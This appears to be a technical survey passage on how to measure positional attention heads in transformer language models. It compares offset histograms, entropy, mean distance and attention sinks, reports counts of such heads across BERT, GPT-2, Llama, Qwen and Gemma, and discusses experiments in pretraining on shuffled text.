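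Sinks lower the average weight too. Cheng and colleagues leave out entries that involve the first four positions, but their definition does not rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. A head that puts 0.55 of its weight on the first token and 0.45 on the previous token therefore scores about 0.45. Rescaling would raise that score to 1, but it would also give a 1 to a head with 0.98 on the first token and 0.02 on the previous token. The unscaled average is a better guide to how much of the head's output comes from the previous token, while the rescaled average better shows which token the head attends to most when we ignore the sink.

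A weighted histogram adds every attention weight at its own offset instead of counting targets, so the total over all offsets is 1. For head C, it shows a peak of 0.45 at offset −1 and spreads the separator's 0.55 over 19 offsets, at 0.029 each. Of these measures, it is the closest replacement for the original plot.

Like the plot of maxima, this histogram is biased towards short offsets, because more tokens have a partner there. Dividing by the number of such tokens corrects for this and gives the average weight w(k), but it also magnifies sinks at the longest offsets. In head C, only token 2 has a partner at +18, and that partner is the separator, so the average weight there is 0.55, higher than the true positional peak at −1. Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the earliest positions and going no further back than 5,000 tokens, which leaves at least 1,000 pairs per document.

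Voita and colleagues call a head's average maximum weight its confidence. This measure separates heads A and B but doesn't show where the largest weight goes. Head C's confidence of 0.55 comes entirely from the separator, and it would fall to 0.45 if we ignored the separator, as Voita and colleagues do with the end-of-sentence symbol.

Entropy is 0 when one token receives all the weight and ln n when n tokens share it equally, which is 2.996 for 20 tokens. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of attended tokens, which is about 1.9 for head A, 20 for head B and 2 for head C. In BERT's last layer, Clark and colleagues found that attention from the start marker had an average entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. They consider this reasonable because one of BERT's training tasks uses the start marker's final vector to judge whether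 two passages belong together.

Entropy doesn't measure which positions receive attention, since shuffling the weights in a row leaves it unchanged. A perfect previous-token head and a head that always attends to the verb can therefore have the same entropy. In a causal model, the maximum entropy for token i is ln i, so the average tends to rise with the length of the text. Dividing each token's entropy by ln i makes texts of different lengths easier to compare, though token 1 has to be left out because ln 1 is 0.

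**Mean distance** is the average distance in tokens between an attending token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. It distinguishes local heads from broad ones, but a few distant tokens can dominate it. Head C's mean distance of 5.40 is close to head B's 6.44, although head C gives nearly half of its attention to the previous token. Even without sinks, the mean may be a distance at which the head doesn't attend to any token. For example, a head that divides its attention equally between offsets −1 and −9 has a mean distance of 5. Using signed offsets would not help, because equal weights at −1 and +1 would average to 0, the offset of the token itself.

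In this example, head C is close to head A in entropy and to head B in mean distance. Its confidence and average weight at −1 are both about halfway between those of A and B. But its confidence comes from the separator, and we have to know which offset to examine before we can calculate the average weight.

The other measures detect positional attention, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, subtract the positional average to see what remains. They trained models of GPT-2's smaller size, with 12 layers of 12 heads, on strings from artificial grammars. Each grammar starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces every symbol with two or three others, producing nested phrases in strings of up to 729 tokens.

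Allen-Zhu and Li plotted the share of each head's attention that goes to tokens at least a given distance back. They found that the attention weights depended mainly on the distance between tokens, even in a model that received position only through vectors added to the input. Some heads concentrated on short distances and others on long ones. The curve is smoother than a histogram and still uses all the weights, but a narrow peak at one offset appears only as a small step.

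Subtracting each head's average weight at every distance from the individual weights left a pattern clearly related to the grammar. Tokens at the end of a phrase attended more than average to the ends of other phrases, especially the nearest ones. The effect was strongest at the phrase endings and fell quickly one or two tokens away. A plot of offsets could not show this because phrases vary in length, so their endings lie at many different distances.

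Allen-Zhu and Li also trained one model whose attention weights depended only on relative position and another whose heads took plain averages over windows of various lengths. On one of the hardest grammars, they scored how far each model's predictions were from the true probabilities, with 0 being a perfect match. The position-only model scored 0.00093 and the plain-average model 0.00112. Both did better than the original design with added position vectors (0.00455) but worse than a model that combined content with relative position (0.00043). Attention by distance alone was therefore enough for good predictions on this grammar. Position may matter less in natural text, however, because the grammar's strings contain few distinct symbols, so each token carries less information than a word does.

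Subtraction has two weaknesses. It removes any attention that usually occurs at the same distance, whatever its cause. If a head attends from nouns to adjectives and the adjective is almost always the previous word, subtracting the average removes much of that grammatical pattern. Subtraction also leaves sinks nearly intact. In head C, token 10 gives 0.55 to the separator ten places ahead, but the average weight at +10 is 0.06 because the separator is at a different offset from the other tokens. The remaining 0.49 could look like attention to meaningful content.

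### Adding up the pieces of a word

Whole attention distributions also let us measure attention to words instead of tokens. Suppose a token gives 0.40 of its attention to "cat" and 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 to the three pieces of a longer word. The maximum is at "cat", but the longer word receives 0.55 in total. We cannot recover that total from the maxima alone.

Clark and colleagues converted BERT's token-level attention weights to word-level weights. They added the weights to the pieces of a split word and averaged the weights from them. Each word's outgoing weights then still sum to 1, and researchers can measure offsets in words with any of the formulas above. About 8% of the words in their data were split, so the conversion method affects a minority of words, but it could matter more for models with smaller vocabularies.

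### Lines hundreds or thousands of tokens away

The average weight at an offset can reveal patterns that would be very hard to find from the maxima. Cheng and colleagues found lines between offsets −500 and −5000 in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B using a threshold of 0.001, a hundredth of their threshold for nearby tokens.

The table shows five of these heads. Their names follow the researchers' numbering, which starts at 0 for both layers and heads, so L6H2 is head 2 in layer 6. The last column gives each head's average weight on documents as a multiple of the weight that a causal head with evenly spread attention would have at that offset.

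| Model and head | Offset | Average weight, documents | Average weight, random tokens | Multiple of even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, L0H29 | −563 | 0.0013 | 0.0007 | 3 |
| Llama-3-8B, L1H18 | −3827 | 0.0010 | 0.0080 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, L0H7 | −937 | 0.0031 | 0.0067 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, L6H2 | −2294 | 0.0075 | 0.0232 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, L3H24 | −3713 | 0.0029 | 0.0011 | 14 |

Cheng and colleagues justify the threshold by noting that it is five times the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly over 5,000 tokens, which is 0.0002. But a token nearer the start of the text can attend to fewer tokens, so its even share is larger. Adjusted for this, the chance level is about 0.00045 at offset −500 and 0.00018 at −5000, so the threshold is just over twice the chance level at the near end of the range and more than five times at the far end. On random tokens, L0H29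 in Llama falls below the threshold, to less than twice its chance level. The evidence for L6H2 in Qwen is much stronger, because its average weight is 29 times the chance level on documents and triples on random tokens, where related content cannot explain it.

L6H2 also shows why a plot of maxima would probably miss these lines. The same head passes the threshold of 0.1 at offset −1. Its average weight at −2294 is 0.0075, so its weight there can exceed 0.1 for at most 7.5% of tokens. In most rows, the previous token or another nearby token probably receives the most attention. Cheng and colleagues list 21 distant offsets for this head, some of them adjacent, such as −2293, −2294 and −2295. Their average weights add up to between 3% and 16% of the head's attention, which is measurable, but any one of these offsets rarely has the largest weight in a row.

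A distant line could still appear in the maxima of a very diffuse head. In a text of 6,000 tokens, a weight of 0.003 can be the largest in its row, as 0.06 is in head B. The study does not report maxima, so it is unclear how often this happens.

Lowering the threshold to 0.001 everywhere would not work. Cheng and colleagues found that almost every head would then count as slash-dominant at offsets closer than −10, because nearby tokens in natural text receive more attention. They also left out the range from −5 to −499, where they expect related content to affect the weights too much to isolate the effect of position. They would therefore have missed any positional lines at those distances.

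The researchers found no distant lines in Gemma-7B. In the main text, they attribute this to the model's limited context length, although they had already used 6,000-token documents to measure its short offsets. The absence may therefore come from a real difference between the models or from how the researchers applied the search to Gemma.

### When the maximum is enough

A weight above 0.5 is always the largest in its row, so a high average weight at an offset guarantees many targets there. Let p be the share of attending tokens whose target is at that offset. The other tokens give it at most 0.5 each, which means that the average weight w cannot exceed p + 0.5(1 − p). Rearranging gives:

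```
p ≥ 2w − 1
```

In Gemma-7B, the strongest previous-token head has an average weight of 0.904 at −1, so at least 81% of its targets must be there. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest such head has an average weight of 0.699, which guarantees only 40%. An average below 0.5 does not guarantee any targets at −1, so head C can have an average weight of 0.45 there and no targets.

We can also work in the other direction if we know the head's confidence c. Tokens with targets elsewhere contribute at most 1 − p to the average maximum weight, so the average weight at the offset must satisfy:

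```
w ≥ c + p − 1
```

If 90% of a head's targets are at −1 and its confidence is 0.8, its average weight there is at least 0.7. For head B, with p = 1 and c = 0.06, the minimum is only 0.06. Reporting confidence beside the maximum-offset distribution therefore adds only one number per head and is enough to identify heads like B. Identifying heads like C requires another number, the share of targets that fall on the first token or on a separator.

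The maximum also suits questions about which token a head selects, rather than how much attention that token receives. Clark and colleagues used it to test whether heads find grammatical relations, taking the most-attended other word as the head's prediction. They ignored the start marker and separators, but report that this made little difference to the accuracy of most heads. In a first search through hundreds of heads, a high share of targets at one offset is a good reason to look more closely at a head, but a low share is a weaker reason to discard it, especially in layers where much of the attention goes to sinks.

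## Which heads are positional, and in which layers

Researchers have counted positional heads in more than a dozen models since 2019. These heads make up from well under 1% to more than a quarter of those examined, depending on the threshold and the text. Among positional heads that don't attend to the current token, most favour the previous or next one.

### Translation and summarisation models

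Voita and colleagues trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, each on 2.5 million sentence pairs, and another English–Russian model on 6 million subtitle pairs. For every language pair, they found encoder heads that met their 90% rule, always at offset −1 or +1. Each of these heads had an average maximum weight above 0.8. By the inequality w ≥ c + p − 1, each head gave its preferred neighbour at least about 0.7 of its attention on average.

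Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, reported even higher weights for an English–German model. Three heads attended to the previous token, with a median average weight of 93.5%, and one attended to the next token, with about 95%. The researchers then replaced softmax with α-entmax, which can set small weights to exactly zero. It is the same as softmax at α = 1 and gives sparser weights as α increases. With α fixed at 1.5, the model again had three previous-token heads, at a median of 94.4%. When each head learned its own α between 1 and 2, there were four, at 95.9%. The strongest of the four learned an α of 1.91 and the weakest 1.18, which is close to softmax. Allowing exact zeros therefore raised the weights a little, but they were already close to 100% with softmax.

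The same model had a head in its first encoder layer that usually attended to the current token. When the tokenizer had split a word, this head spread its attention over the word's pieces, with 99% staying within the word. A distribution of offsets to the most-attended token would peak at 0 but would not show this spread.

Baan and colleagues found a larger share of positional heads in their summarisation model, which has 32 encoder heads and 32 decoder cross-attention heads. From heat maps, they judged that the vast majority of encoder heads focused on preceding, following or surrounding words. Using the neighbour ratio, they confirmed a focus on relative position in at least nine encoder heads and four decoder heads. The two results may differ because a head can spread its attention over a whole neighbourhood without giving either adjacent token the largest weight.

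In their follow-up paper, Baan and colleagues counted six encoder heads with a ratio of 0.8 or more, down from nine in the earlier paper, and at least five decoder heads with a ratio of 0.7 or more. The two papers report identical summary-quality scores, so the models are almost certainly the same. The count probably fell because the follow-up used a stricter threshold than the earlier paper, which states none. A second model, trained from different random starting values, had a similar number of positional heads but lacked the first model's head for place names. Positional heads may therefore recur more reliably between training runs than some heads that respond to content, although two models are little evidence.

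### BERT and GPT-2

Clark and colleagues found that nine of BERT's 144 heads (6%) give more than half of their attention, on average, to either the previous token or the next one. Four attend to the previous token, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8 (counting from 1). Five attend to the next token, with one each in layers 1, 3 and 6 and two in layer 2. None of the nine is in the last four layers. Most of BERT's heads give little attention to the current token.

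In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) calculated the average attention weight at every offset for each head in all layers, using 1,800 examples of at most 64 tokens from a collection of sentence pairs. In the first layers, the heads put more weight on earlier tokens than on later ones, and three heads in layer 2 put almost none on later tokens. In the later layers, most heads put more weight on later tokens. The German and Arabic versions of BERT showed the same shift.

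The strongest positional heads do not follow this trend. Clark and colleagues found next-token heads in layers 1 to 6 and previous-token heads in layers 2 to 8, so the previous-token heads are, if anything, later. BERT's special tokens are another possible explanation for the shift. Early heads attend heavily to the start marker, which precedes every other token, and middle heads attend heavily to the separators, the last of which follows every other token. Pascual and colleagues do not mention removing either from their averages. They also divide by the number of tokens that have a partner at each offset, which magnifies attention sinks at the longest distances. Recomputing the averages without special tokens would show how much of the shift remains.

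Pascual and colleagues then used gradients to trace each head's output back to the original input tokens, and found that earlier and later tokens contributed much more evenly, especially after layer 4. They explain that the vectors in later layers already contain information from earlier tokens, so a head that attends forwards still picks up some of it. An offset of +1 in layer 10 refers to the next vector in that layer, which no longer represents the next word alone.

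GPT-2 can attend only backwards, so attention distance measures how far back a head attends. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured the mean attention distance in the smallest version of GPT-2 on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They excluded attention to the first token, which received 57% of all attention on average. The mean distance was greatest in the deepest layers. Distances also varied widely among heads in the same layer, with a standard deviation of 3.6 tokens across heads, so a deep layer with a large average could still contain a previous-token head.

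Vig and Belinkov also measured how much each head's attention pattern changes from one sentence to another. For the first ten tokens of each sentence, they compared every attention weight with its average for the same pair of positions:

```
variability = Σ |aᵢⱼ − average aᵢⱼ| / (2 Σ aᵢⱼ)
```

The sums run over all sentences and pairs of positions. A value of 0 means that the attention pattern is the same in every sentence. Many heads in the first layers had low values, which suggests that position matters more than content there. But low variability does not imply a fixed offset, since one head in the first layer spread its attention about evenly over all preceding tokens. The lowest value in the model, 0.004, belonged to L4H11, a previous-token head in the fifth layer. Layers and heads are numbered from 0 throughout this section unless stated otherwise.

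### Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma

The most detailed lists for current types of model come from Cheng and colleagues, who examined Gemma-7B and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their threshold is an average weight of 0.1 on long documents, far lower than the 0.5 that Clark and colleagues used for BERT. Counting the heads named in their appendix gives these totals:

| Offset | Gemma-7B (448 heads) | Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) | Qwen2.5-7B (784 heads) |
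|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 61 | 23 |
| −1 | 39 | 50 | 86 |
| −2 | 6 | 7 | 43 |
| −3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| −4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A head can appear in several rows, so a column's total is not the number of distinct heads. At offset −1, the share is 9% in Gemma, 5% in Llama and 11% in Qwen. The models are similar in size, but Qwen has more than twice as many previous-token heads as Gemma and fewer than a third as many heads at offset 0.

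Few of the heads at −2 are specific to that offset. Of the 56 heads in that row, 43 also pass the threshold at −1, so most of them spread their attention over several recent tokens. The highest average weight at −2 in any of the three models is 0.302, for L0H1 in Gemma, which passes the threshold at every offset from −1 to −4. None of the models has a head at −2 comparable to its strongest previous-token heads.

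The next table shows the three strongest heads at −1 in each model:

| Model and head | Average weight, documents | Average weight, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.999 |
| Gemma-7B, L19H13 | 0.364 | 0.741 |
| Gemma-7B, L13H3 | 0.333 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3-8B, L0H2 | 0.560 | 0.656 |
| Llama-3-8B, L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.701 |
| Llama-3-8B, L1H20 | 0.333 | 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, L21H15 | 0.699 | 0.840 |
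| Qwen2.5-7B, L13H13 | 0.664 | 0.904 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, L0H6 | 0.655 | 0.572 |

At the BERT threshold of 0.5, Gemma would have one previous-token head, Llama two and Qwen at least three. Llama's two are only 0.2% of its heads. On random tokens, however, all nine heads in the table exceed 0.5. A count on documents therefore misses heads that turn to the previous token when the text gives them little else to attend to. (Cheng and colleagues' main text once calls the first Qwen head L21H5, but their appendix has no such head at this offset.)

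Xu counted previous-token heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses only part of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Eight of Pythia's 128 heads reached Xu's threshold of 100 times the baseline, as did nine of OLMo's 256 and eight of OLMoE's 256. Halving the threshold raised the counts to 13, 11 and 12. Xu measured only at the last position of each synthetic 256-token sequence. When Xu repeated the classification at five positions in a smaller model, seven of nine previous-token heads kept their label at all five.

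*Positional* can also mean more than attention at a fixed offset. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) scores the 512 heads of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for positional behaviour and for symbolic behaviour, which depends on what the tokens are, and finds mostly symbolic behaviour. This agrees with the low counts above, although the scores can't be converted into a number of previous-token heads.

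### How well the early-layer rule holds

Positional heads are commonly said to sit in the early layers. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) supports this for a model with multi-head latent attention, which derives a layer's keys and values from one compressed vector per token. The study classified 192 heads on 50 short children's stories, each cut to 64 tokens, and found previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5. All five of the model's induction heads were in layer 12.

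The heads that Cheng and colleagues list at offset −1 fit the rule less well. The table divides each model's layers into four equal groups:

| Group of layers | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 22 (56%) | 17 (34%) | 43 (50%) |
| Second quarter | 4 (10%) | 12 (24%) | 11 (13%) |
| Third quarter | 6 (15%) | 9 (18%) | 9 (10%) |
| Last quarter | 7 (18%) | 12 (24%) | 23 (27%) |

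If positional heads were spread evenly, each quarter of the layers would hold 25% of them. The first quarter holds about 50% in Gemma and Qwen but only 34% in Llama, which has none in layers 2 and 3. Every model has some in the last quarter, and Qwen has slightly more than 25% there. Of the nine strongest heads, four are in the first two layers and five are in layer 13 or later.

All three models have previous-token heads even in their last layer. Gemma has one (L27H5), Llama has three and Qwen has one (L27H8). The Gemma and Llama heads also pass the threshold at offset 0, so they divide their attention between the current and previous tokens, among others. Qwen's head passes only at −1.

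Heads at offset 0, which attend to the current token, have a different distribution again. In the last layer, 12 of Gemma's 16 heads and 18 of Llama's 32 pass the threshold at this offset, but none of Qwen's 28 do. Qwen has 23 such heads in total, none before layer 14 and 11 of them in layers 17 to 20, where no head passes at −1. Two of Qwen's heads, L18H7 and L19H0, have an average weight of 1.000 on the current token, both on documents and on random tokens.

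Xu describes previous-token heads as concentrated in layers 0 to 3. The strongest one in each model is often deeper:

| Model | Number of layers | Strongest previous-token head | Place in the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style model, 124M | 12 | L6H9 | 7th layer |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | L3H2 | 4th layer |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | L5H2 | 6th layer |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | L3H5 | 4th layer |
| OLMo 1B | 16 | L11H10 | 12th layer |
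| OLMoE | 16 | L8H10 | 9th layer |

In half of these models, the strongest head is in the second half of the network. OLMoE fits the rule worst, since three of its four strongest previous-token heads are in layers 6 and 8.

Attention sinks probably make the early layers look more positional than they are. Xu found that heads favouring the first token make up 54% of all heads in Pythia 1B and 78% in OLMo 1B, but found none in the first two layers of any model tested. Vig and Belinkov also found that GPT-2's first layers give little attention to the first token. An early head can therefore put nearly all its attention on neighbouring tokens, while a deeper head that otherwise favours the same tokens may put half of its attention on a sink. A fixed threshold for the average weight will then count only the early head as positional.

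When random tokens replace documents, the five strong heads in layer 13 or later all gain between 0.14 and 0.42, while the three in layer 0 change by less than 0.1. L1H20 in Llama is an exception among the early heads, with a gain of 0.42. Something in ordinary documents, either related content or a sink, draws the deeper heads' attention away from the previous token. To separate the two causes, we would need to know where the rest of each head's attention goes.

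Heads in early layers do not always have a short reach either. L0H29 and L1H18 in Llama and L0H7 in Qwen are all in the first two layers, yet they have faint lines hundreds or thousands of tokens back. Their weights at those offsets are too small to contradict the finding that GPT-2's average attention distance grows with depth, but researchers who want to find a model's positional heads still have to search every layer.

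### Position or grammar?

A peak at −1 doesn't establish whether a head follows grammar or only position. GPT-2's L4H11 seems to follow grammar but may only be attending to the previous token. Vig and Belinkov measured the share of each head's attention that connects words a parser marks as grammatically dependent. L4H11 had the highest share of all 144 heads, 0.42, although it was also the head least affected by the words in the sentence. In their corpus, a token has a 42% chance of a grammatical link with the token before it, so a head that always attends to the previous token would score 0.42 without using grammar.

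For this reason, Voita and colleagues compared each head with a rule that always guesses the most frequent relative position for a relation. Clark and colleagues made a similar comparison for BERT, using newspaper text with grammatical annotations and choosing the best fixed offset for each relation. The table gives a selection of the results, with the attending word first:

| Study | Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
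|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | verb → object | 78% | 41% |
| Voita and colleagues | subject → verb | 52% | 35% |
| Voita and colleagues | adjective → noun | 82% | 72% |
| Voita and colleagues | noun → adjective | 74% | 72% |
| Voita and colleagues | verb → adverb | 48% | 46% |
| Clark and colleagues | object → verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Clark and colleagues | determiner → noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
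| Clark and colleagues | verb particle → verb | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Clark and colleagues | modifying noun → main noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |

No single offset can explain the results for verbs and their objects, because the distance between them varies too much. The same holds for determiners such as "the", which often have an adjective between them and their noun. For noun to adjective, the head's small advantage shrinks to one point (81% against 80%) in the model trained on subtitles. Accuracy alone can mislead for verb particles, such as "up" in "give up". The head scores 99.1%, the highest figure in the table, but always guessing the preceding word gives 91.4%.

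Voita and colleagues call a head syntactic only if its accuracy is at least 10% above the baseline. The best noun-to-adjective head fails this test, but it may still use grammar. Nouns whose adjective is not next to them are the informative cases, but they hardly affect overall accuracy.

Whether a head looks positional can depend on the relation used to test it. In BERT, head 10 in layer 4, by Clark and colleagues' numbering, is the best head for several relations in which the best fixed guess is the next word. For a noun that modifies another noun, as in "stock market", it is only 0.2 points more accurate than that guess, so on this relation alone it would look purely positional. For the auxiliary in a passive verb, such as "was" in "was quickly sold", its accuracy is 82.5%, compared with 40.5% for the fixed guess.

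The nine strong heads in Gemma, Llama and Qwen do not depend on grammar, since they keep more than half of their attention on the previous token even in random text.

A head's output can carry grammatical information even when position alone decides where the head attends. Hoover and colleagues took the word "of" from the phrase "the din of her city" and examined 50 matches for it. The BERT head they call 2-0 attended to the next word in all 50. The matched tokens also tended to be prepositions, and the words after them were often possessives such as "her" or "its".

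Hoover and colleagues conclude that the head has learned to attend to possessives that follow prepositions, but a simpler explanation is that it always attends to the next word. Its output for "of" would then consist mainly of information about "her", and a search for similar outputs would return tokens that precede similar words. Many words that precede a possessive are prepositions, so the grammatical pattern in the matches would come from the words the head copies from, while the offset histogram would describe where it attends.

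## What shuffled training text does to the offsets

In ordinary text, position and grammar are hard to separate because related words tend to be adjacent. Shuffling the words before training breaks most of that connection. A neighbouring word then gives little more information about the current one than any other word in the sentence does, so a model should gain little from heads that attend to it. While trying to explain a puzzling result from another group, Ravishankar and colleagues nevertheless found a preference for adjacent tokens in a model trained on shuffled sentences.

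### The puzzle

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, studied how much the success of BERT-style models depends on word order. They trained several copies of RoBERTa base, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. One copy learned from natural text, and another from text in which the words of each sentence were shuffled so that none stayed in its original place. A third learned from natural text but had no position embeddings.

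They then fine-tuned each copy, training it a little further on labelled examples in natural word order. The tasks came from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, and from PAWS, where the task is to decide whether two sentences with nearly the same words have the same meaning. The table gives percentage accuracy on four tasks. The last column is for a model that was fine-tuned without pretraining.

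| Task | Natural text | Shuffled words | No position embeddings | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions ask the same thing? (QQP) | 91.3 | 91.0 | 87.8 | 81.5 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 92.5 | 89.1 | 77.6 | 62.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 86.1 | 82.6 | 63.4 | 65.7 |
| Same words, same meaning? (PAWS) | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 | 56.6 |

Across the seven tasks scored by accuracy, shuffling the words lowered the score by 3.3 points on average, while removing the position embeddings lowered it by about 18. If natural word order matters so little in pretraining, it is odd that a model needs position information at all.

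Part of the explanation is that the shuffled-word model can still learn about word order during fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning examples, accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks. But the position embeddings have to be present during pretraining. Ravishankar and colleagues gave the no-position model random position embeddings just before fine-tuning, and four of the five tasks did not improve. The exception, MNLI, also improved slightly when they added random noise instead, so the gain probably had nothing to do with position. Pretraining on shuffled text therefore seems to teach a model something about using positions.

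The model may also learn which words belong together from text shuffled within sentences. RoBERTa's input can hold many sentences, up to 512 tokens in total, and nearby tokens usually come from the same sentence. A model with position embeddings can use this even if the order within each sentence is random. When Sinha and colleagues trained another copy on text with words shuffled across the whole 512-token stretch, the average loss rose from 3.3 points to 9.9, nearly half of the way to the no-position model. Shared sentences thus make it useful for a head to favour nearby tokens in general, though not the immediate neighbour in particular.

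### The offset plot

Ravishankar and colleagues applied the maximum-offset count to the shuffled-word and no-position models, using 100 Book Corpus sentences and six of the 12 layers. The no-position model had the more uniform pattern. The shuffled-word model tended to attend to adjacent tokens even in its first layer, which the researchers compare to a convolution's sliding window.

They made a second comparison with small models they trained for 24 hours on one GPU with 100,000 Book Corpus sentences. These models have one head per layer and vectors a twelfth of the usual size. For one model, the researchers shuffled whole words and then split them into subwords; for the other, they split the words first and then shuffled the pieces. They report very similar differences between these two models and conclude that shuffling after the split influences attention in the early layers.

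The no-position model is a useful control because its heads cannot respond to distance. If a sentence were shuffled many times, the model's targets at non-zero offsets would follow the triangular shape of the chance baseline, whatever the model had learned. In natural sentences, any extra peak near zero must come from related words standing close together (or from the way the software resolves ties). The control includes this effect of word placement, which a calculated chance baseline leaves out.

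One weakness of this control is that a flat offset plot could partly reflect a model that has learned very little, since Haviv and colleagues found that bidirectional models fail to converge without positional information. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) partly address this concern in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*. They trained BERT-style models with and without position embeddings on an artificial language whose true probabilities they could calculate. With one hidden token per sentence, the two models did about equally well. As the researchers hid more tokens, the model without position embeddings fell behind, but its predictions stayed close to the correct probabilities for an unordered set of words. It had learned which words go together without reconstructing their order, as the control requires.

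### How shuffled text can teach adjacency

Sinha and colleagues shuffled words before the tokenizer split them, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in order. Suppose a tokenizer splits "birdwatching" into three pieces:

```
natural text:              She · enjoys · bird · watch · ing · today
words shuffled, then split: today · bird · watch · ing · She · enjoys
split, then pieces shuffled: watch · today · She · ing · enjoys · bird
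```

If training hides "watch" in the middle row, the best clues are "bird" at offset −1 and "ing" at +1. Adjacent pieces are the best clues for every split word, however thoroughly the words are shuffled. A head that always attends to neighbouring tokens will therefore help to predict word pieces, and it can keep attending to them even where the neighbour is a different word. In the bottom row, the clues are scattered, so a head can't find them at a fixed offset. The effect should be stronger in the small models, whose tokenizer splits more words.

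Keeping each word's pieces together is not enough for good results on GLUE. Sinha and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on words drawn at random from the whole corpus according to their frequency. This kept the pieces of each word together but made the sentences meaningless, and the model scored 18 points below the natural-text model on average. The shuffled-word model's good scores must therefore depend largely on learning which words occur in the same sentence. Any positional heads it acquired from word pieces may have helped, but we can't tell from the scores how much.

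The middle row of the example also keeps "She enjoys" together by chance. In a random order of n words, two original neighbours stay adjacent and in order with probability 1/n, which is 5% for a sentence of 20 words but 20% for a sentence of five. Because every word must move, a three-word sentence has only two possible orders, and each keeps one of the two original pairs. Sinha and colleagues measured the overlap between shuffled and original text on a million sentences with BLEU, a score for matching sequences of words. For sequences of up to two words, the mean score was 0.493. If they used the standard formula, which combines the matches for single words and pairs, about a quarter of the pairs matched. For sequences of up to four words, the mean score was only 0.040.

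Sentence length provides a weaker clue, which remains even when the pieces are shuffled after splitting. Some words, such as "thank" in "thank you", are more common in short sentences, while a token in 25th place must belong to a long one. Position is therefore related to which words are likely. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this by training small models on artificial text. When they shuffled tokens across the whole corpus and kept only the sentence lengths, the embeddings of different positions showed no correlation. They then split the vocabulary in half and drew 80% of the tokens in short sentences from one half and 80% of those in long sentences from the other, and the position embeddings were correlated.

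*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, repeats this explanation. But the 80% division is probably much sharper than any in real English, and Ravishankar and colleagues do not report offsets for either artificial text. Also, a model can use sentence length to estimate roughly where a token is in a sentence, but that gives it no reason to prefer the adjacent token. Word pieces explain a preference for offsets −1 and +1 much better.

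The position embeddings fit that explanation. In the full-scale shuffled models, the correlation between two position embeddings depends mainly on the distance between the positions, and over short ranges it falls as that distance grows. In the small models, shuffling before the split also produces bands of stronger and weaker correlation, but shuffling after it does not. Ravishankar and colleagues suggest that the bands are a by-product of attention at fixed offsets.

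Such attention requires a model to learn how neighbouring positions relate throughout its input, because each position has its own vector. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) tested this in models trained on natural text by shifting the position numbers of whole sentences, so that they started at 101 instead of 1, for example. GPT-2, BART and OPT became much less accurate at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, while RoBERTa lost far less accuracy. RoBERTa may therefore be better than the others at learning relative distances from absolute positions.

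The shuffling code may have introduced another regularity. Sinha and colleagues started their random-number generator from the same value for every sentence, so sentences of equal length could all receive the same new order. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) found in *Mission* that GPT-2 models can exploit this. They shuffled the text after splitting it into tokens, and the models predicted it better when the order depended only on sentence length than when each sentence had a fresh random order. Sinha and colleagues had checked their own result by training a model with varied starting values. Most of its scores hardly changed, and its PAWS score rose from 89.7% to 92.0%. A fixed order is also unlikely to explain a peak at the adjacent offsets, because it would still put most related words at irregular distances.

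### What the vectors contain

Ravishankar and colleagues also tested whether the models' final-layer vectors contain information about word order. They ran natural sentences of up to 30 tokens through each model and collected the resulting vectors. Without changing the model, they then trained a linear classifier on these vectors to predict which of two words came first, and a linear regression to predict each word's position. The regression's R² is the share of the variation in position that it explains.

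| Model | Correct order of two words, 10,000 training examples | R² for position |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 80.4% | 0.68 |
| Shuffled words | 71.8% | 0.60 |
| No position embeddings | 50.2% | 0.03 |

On the ordering task, the shuffled-word model was 8.6 points behind, and about 16 points behind with 2,000 or 5,000 training examples. For this task, the researchers therefore go too far when they conclude that it does not appear to matter whether the position embeddings come from natural or shuffled text.

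The regression is also less informative than it looks, because it can recover the position whatever text the model learned from if enough of the position embedding survives to the last layer. A comparison with an untrained model that has position embeddings would show how much of the 0.60 comes from the architecture alone. The ordering task is more demanding because the researchers kept two positions out of the classifier's training data. The classifier can succeed on those positions only if the position embeddings have some regular structure that extends to them.

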